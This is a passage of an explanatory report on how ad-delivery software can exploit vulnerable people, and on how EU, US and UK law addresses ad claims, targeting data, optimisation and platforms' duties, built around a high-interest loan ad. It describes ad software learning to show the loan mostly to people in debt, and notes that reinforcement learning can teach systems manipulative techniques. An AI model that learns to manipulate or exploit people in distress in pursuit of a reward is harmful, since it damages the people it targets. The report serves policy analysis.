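Platforms can object that safeguards reduce the revenue that pays for free services and hurt small advertisers most. Tests of the VRS suggest this concern is reasonable. In the paired tests, ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people for the same $20 budget, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Researchers call this levelling down, because the gap between groups shrinks without either group seeing more ads.

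Much of that cost came from how the systems were designed. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than the VRS did and cost advertisers less. Similarly, at Pinterest, adjusting the user term to each type of campaign recovered most of the revenue that the uniform term had lost.

Other safeguards cost more. Verifying every advertiser, which Meta decided against, would have reduced its revenue, although some of that revenue came from fraudsters. Restricting data can also raise advertisers' costs, as Apple's tracking limits did for companies that relied heavily on Facebook.

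Fixed costs are hardest on small sellers. A $50 identity check adds 50% to the cost of a first $100 campaign but only 0.05% to the cost of a $100,000 one. A platform can avoid this by paying for the checks itself or by recovering the cost as a percentage of what each advertiser spends.

Putting a price on harm creates a different problem, because a new seller has no record. If the system charges new sellers based on the average harm in their category, an honest shop in a category full of scams will pay for other people's fraud until it has enough satisfied customers. If the system charges new sellers as if they were honest, fraudsters will keep opening new accounts. Verifying identities makes it easier to trust new sellers, because a fraudster can exploit that trust only once.

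Honest small sellers also lose when deceptive ads outbid them. Ad B in the auction above could belong to a small shop, and it wins only because the auction penalizes ads for hides. No public experiment seems to have measured how such a penalty affects small advertisers overall. A platform could measure this by varying the penalty at random across separate markets and reporting the results by size of advertiser.

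## What does the law require?

Platforms have little commercial reason to adopt safeguards that reduce their revenue, so whether they adopt them depends largely on what the law requires. Rules can govern the claims in an ad, the data used to decide who sees it, how the software optimises, or whether the platform looks for harm and reduces it. Applying these rules to a single case shows how much each one covers.

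Suppose a licensed lender offers €500 now in return for €600 in a month, an annual rate of about 820%, in a country where that rate is legal. Its ad states the cost correctly. The lender asks a platform to find as many borrowers as its budget allows and sets no limits on who sees the ad. Within weeks the software shows the ad mostly to people who are behind on their rent, because they respond most often. Some borrowers pay €100 every month to put off repayment. After a year they have paid €1,200 and still owe €500.

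### What an ad may claim

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive selling and lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One of them is falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time, to rush people into a decision. The restarting countdown on the jacket ad is therefore already illegal in the EU.

In 2013, in a case about a travel brochure, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a misleading claim is unfair even if the trader did what it could to make sure the claim was true. By the same reasoning, a shop whose language model falsely advertises a silicone watch case can't defend itself by pointing to its checks.

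Under a new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, loan ads must also warn that borrowing costs money and must not suggest that a loan will improve someone's finances. Meta's software suggested the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" for a fake investment, and that line would be risky in a loan ad.

The lender in the example can comply with all of these requirements, because its ad is accurate and carries the warning. The harm comes from who sees the ad.

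### Which data may choose the audience

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, restricts ads based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things about a person. Platforms may not base this profiling on special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. They also may not show ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

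Consent doesn't lift the ban on sensitive data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that the ban applies even when a platform has a valid legal basis for processing the data. (The GDPR is the EU's general privacy law.)

Debt is not a special category, so the ban doesn't directly protect people who are behind on their rent, though it might protect some of them indirectly. CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, notes that the Court of Justice has extended the special categories to data from which someone could infer a sensitive trait. In 2024, for example, the court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the buyer might not be the patient. If the loan software relies on such orders, it may break the ban. But a neural network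 combines thousands of signals without recording that it has inferred an illness, so it is unclear how a regulator would prove that it had used such an inference.

Another GDPR rule fits the case better. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and generally allows them only with explicit consent, for a contract or under a specific law. Most ads have no such effect, but the regulators' 2018 guidelines give a similar example, in which someone in financial difficulty regularly sees ads for high-interest loans and falls further into debt. The 2026 guidelines add that a platform's choice of what to show someone may count as a decision when the consequences are serious.

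### What the public can see

Under the DSA, every ad must show who paid for it and the main criteria that determine who sees it. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also keep a public database of their ads that records the audience the advertiser chose for each ad and how many people it reached.

For the loan ad, the database would show an open audience and the total number of viewers in each country. It would not show that most of the viewers were behind on their rent, because the delivery system selected them, not the advertiser.

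In November 2026 the Commission asked for evidence on new guidelines for these databases, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). Researchers could respond by asking for data on actual audiences. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) shows the need for such data, concluding that the DSA has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work.

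### When optimisation becomes exploitation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating optimisation itself. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system aims to materially distort behaviour or has that effect, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

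A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to exploit people, because an effect is enough. The Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, mention that a system can learn manipulative techniques when reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards them.

Under the guidelines, heavy debt can also be a vulnerable economic situation. One of their examples is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes and serious financial difficulty with ads for predatory financial products. The guidelines are more lenient towards a system that affects poorer people inadvertently, for instance because of biased training data. The loan campaign falls somewhere between these two cases. The software found people in distress because distress predicted borrowing, but nobody had instructed it to do so. The platform would have a weaker defence once it knew about the pattern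 and let it continue.

Proving that the ad distorted anyone's behaviour may be harder. A lender could argue that these people needed money and would have borrowed elsewhere. A holdout group that isn't shown the ad would help to settle this. If people in financial difficulty who saw the ad took out no more high-cost loans than similar people in the holdout group, the ad only moved business between lenders.

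The bans mostly don't cover ordinary advertising. The Act's preamble excludes common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, and the guidelines add that personalising ads is not inherently manipulative. The harm threshold also excludes many unfair ads. A man who spends $60 on a jacket because of a false countdown has hardly suffered significant harm, but it is less clear how to treat a million people who each lose $60. No regulator seems to have publicly applied either ban to an ad system.

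### Who counts as vulnerable?

Consumer law can protect the borrower without proof of significant harm. Under the 2005 directive, authorities normally judge an ad by how it would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably observant and careful. If the trader could foresee that a practice would mainly affect a vulnerable group, authorities instead judge it by how it would affect an average member of that group. The outcome of the loan case therefore depends heavily on which people the law treats as vulnerable.

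| Law | Status | Sources of vulnerability | Does it cover someone behind on the rent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Infirmity, age, credulity | Not by its wording, but Commission guidance reads it more broadly |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Disability, age, credulity, or circumstances grave enough to impair judgement | Only if her debts are that grave |
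| AI Act | Bans in force | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation | Probably, if she is heavily in debt |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | In force | Age, health, credulity, the circumstances people are in | Yes, if the trader could foresee it |

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing bans and add rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation.

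Legal scholars disagree about how much the new wording on vulnerability would change. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from fixed categories such as age. But the circumstances have to be grave enough to impair judgement, and being a month behind on the rent may not qualify. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, argues that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to selling.

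The proposal's rule on targeted ads would do little for the borrower. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the rule extends the DSA's limits on sensitive data and minors to companies other than online platforms, and exempts the platforms that the DSA already covers. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits it. The omission is odd because financial distress was among the vulnerabilities that concerned the Commission, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

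Enforcement would become stronger, because the Commission could itself investigate violations that affect much of the EU and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. But as of early December 2026, the European Parliament and the member states have not taken positions. The rules would apply only 12 months after the final law enters into force.

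### The duty to look for harm

The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create at least once a year, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These risks include illegal content and threats to consumer protection or people's wellbeing. Platforms must consider how their systems for choosing and showing ads affect these risks, and the Act lists changing those systems as one possible measure.

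This duty suits the loan case well because it covers legal products and true ads, and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If a platform's software concentrates ads for high-cost loans on people in distress across a whole country, the platform should notice and respond. The weakness is that each platform writes its own assessment, so the Commission has to show that the platform overlooked or played down a risk.

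The European Commission tried to show this on 3 December 2026, when it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect people from scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. It said that millions of deceptive ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU. In its view, Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the risk was, or examined tactics such as AI-generated videos in which public figures seem to recommend an investment. The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission also found that Meta lacked measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools to report them.

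Meta said it "firmly" rejected the findings. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the company said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year. Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue was more than $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be at least $12 billion. Meta once attributed $7 billion in annual revenue to its riskiest scam ads worldwide, so the maximum fine would equal less than two years of that revenue.

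The Commission suggests six remedies, including verifying advertisers, sharing warnings with banks and training the people who review ads. These would help to keep scam ads out or remove them sooner, but would not change how the delivery system treats those that get through, even though Meta's internal documents describe how users who click on one scam ad then see more of them.

An earlier finding deals with personalisation but not ads. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing from addictive design on Instagram and Facebook, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Neither finding decides whether rewarding an ad system for clicks or purchases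 is itself a risk that platforms have to reduce.

### United States: who created the ad?

The main US federal rule is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the FTC enforces. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

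The loan ad is not deceptive. It may be unfair, but the lender would reply that the borrower saw the price and could have scrolled past. A separate law on consumer finance bans "abusive" practices, such as taking unreasonable advantage of people who can't protect their own interests. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said this law can cover platforms that select the audience for lenders' ads, but it withdrew that position in May 2025.

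Even when an ad is unlawful, the platform may be immune. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The immunity doesn't cover information that the platform helped create or develop. Many courts ask whether the platform materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, or only offered neutral tools. They have disagreed about cases where a platform's own software shapes, targets or recommends content.

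| Case | What the platform allegedly did | Ruling on immunity |
|---|---|---|
| *Liapes v. Facebook* (California appeal court, 2023) | Let insurers target ads by age and gender, and used both in its own delivery | Not immune at this stage |
| *Calise v. Meta* (federal appeal court, 2024) | Ran scam ads despite promising in its terms to act against them | Immune from most claims, but not from claims that it broke its promise |
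| *Forrest v. Meta* (federal trial court, 2024) | Used its ad tools to help build and target scam ads that showed a well-known businessman | Too early to decide, so the case could continue |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (federal appeal court, 2024) | Recommended a dangerous challenge to a child | Not immune, because recommending it was TikTok's own speech |
| *M.P. v. Meta* (federal appeal court, 2025) | Ranked racist posts that allegedly radicalised a killer | Immune, because ranking is part of publishing |

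*Liapes* is the case most relevant to optimisation, because the claim covered Facebook's delivery algorithm as well as the choices it offered to advertisers. But the rulings against platforms only allowed cases to continue, and didn't establish that any platform had broken the law.

Platforms should find it harder to claim immunity for ads their software generates. If a fraudster enters one sentence and the software writes ten versions with new promises, the platform has at least helped to write them. Whether platforms are immune for how they deliver ads is less certain, because the courts in *Anderson* and *M.P.* disagreed about whether choosing what to show someone is the platform's own conduct.

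The suits over scam ads may lead to clearer answers. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Rhode Island and private plaintiffs have since filed the suits described earlier. None of these cases seems to have produced a ruling on whether a platform loses its immunity because of optimisation.

### United Kingdom: fraud, and a cap on the price

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the largest social networks to use proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering fraudulent ads, and to remove such ads swiftly once they know about them. The largest search engines have a similar duty to minimise the risk. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

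Before the duty can apply, Ofcom, the communications regulator, has to list the services the duty covers and write a code of practice. Ofcom postponed the list from summer 2025 to July 2026, nearly three years after Parliament passed the Act.

An ad counts as fraudulent if it involves one of several listed offences, such as offering loans without authorisation. The duty would therefore apply to an illegal lender's ad but not to the licensed lender's. Optimisation can still raise other legal questions. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers how existing law applies to profiling and inferences when language models and AI agents run advertising.

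The licensed lender's customers get more protection from a price cap, which is not an advertising rule. Since 2015, the UK has capped the cost of high-cost short-term loans at 0.8% a day, and total charges at the amount borrowed. The cap limits a borrower's losses however well the software finds people in distress. On a £500 loan, the lender could still charge £100 for the first month, because the cap allows £120 for 30 days. But it could never collect £1,200 in charges, because the total can't exceed £500.

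### Should the law regulate the objective?

Industry groups argue that the EU has enough rules and should enforce them. Peters (2026) makes this case for CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*. He warns that more regulation could hold back personalisation that benefits consumers without fixing weak enforcement. The law firm Clifford Chance also considers existing protections robust in *The future of ads regulation in the EU* (2025). In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), retailers also ask legislators to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps in the law.

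False countdowns support this argument, since they persisted after being banned in 2005. A good rule about objectives is also hard to write. An honest shoe shop and a predatory lender may both tell the software to maximise purchases, so banning that goal would hurt the shop as much as the lender. The UK's price cap restricts the lender's dangerous product without affecting the shop.

Critics reply that existing law relies too much on individuals and the authorities. Paterson and colleagues argue that consent-based privacy rights can't deal adequately with targeted advertising, and recommend adding bans, warnings and general rules against unfair conduct. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the Digital Fairness Act would mostly require an off switch for addictive features. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models.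 Galli, writing on AI-Laws, thinks the 2005 directive is a good starting point but that some of its basic concepts need updating for software that continuously experiments on consumers.

Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung* that the Commission's 570-page study on online advertising proposed many new measures. Based on a leaked draft, he expected the Digital Fairness Act to include none of them.

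The case for regulating optimisation is strongest where authorities lack evidence. To show that the loan campaign exploits people, an authority would need to know who saw the ad, what the software was trained to increase and what happened to the borrowers. The platform holds most of the information on the first two, but it may never have tried to find out what happened to the borrowers. Better enforcement of existing law can't easily make up for that missing information.

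A rule could address this without prescribing what the algorithm should optimize. The DETOUR Act, a 2019 US Senate bill that Galli describes, would have required large platforms to disclose experiments intended to increase engagement or purchases, and to have an independent board approve them in advance. Approving every test in advance would be impractical for a bandit algorithm that changes its mix of ads thousands of times a day. A narrower rule could cover ads for loans, gambling and investments, and require platforms to record the reward the algorithm optimizes, measure who actually sees the ads, and keep a holdout group.

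For the loan ad, the platform would compare missed payments among people who could see the ad with missed payments among people in the holdout. It would need repayment records from lenders or credit agencies, including records of loans from the advertiser's competitors. Regulators would have to decide who may combine people's debt records with their browsing histories, and how to prevent the platform's advertising business from using the combined data.
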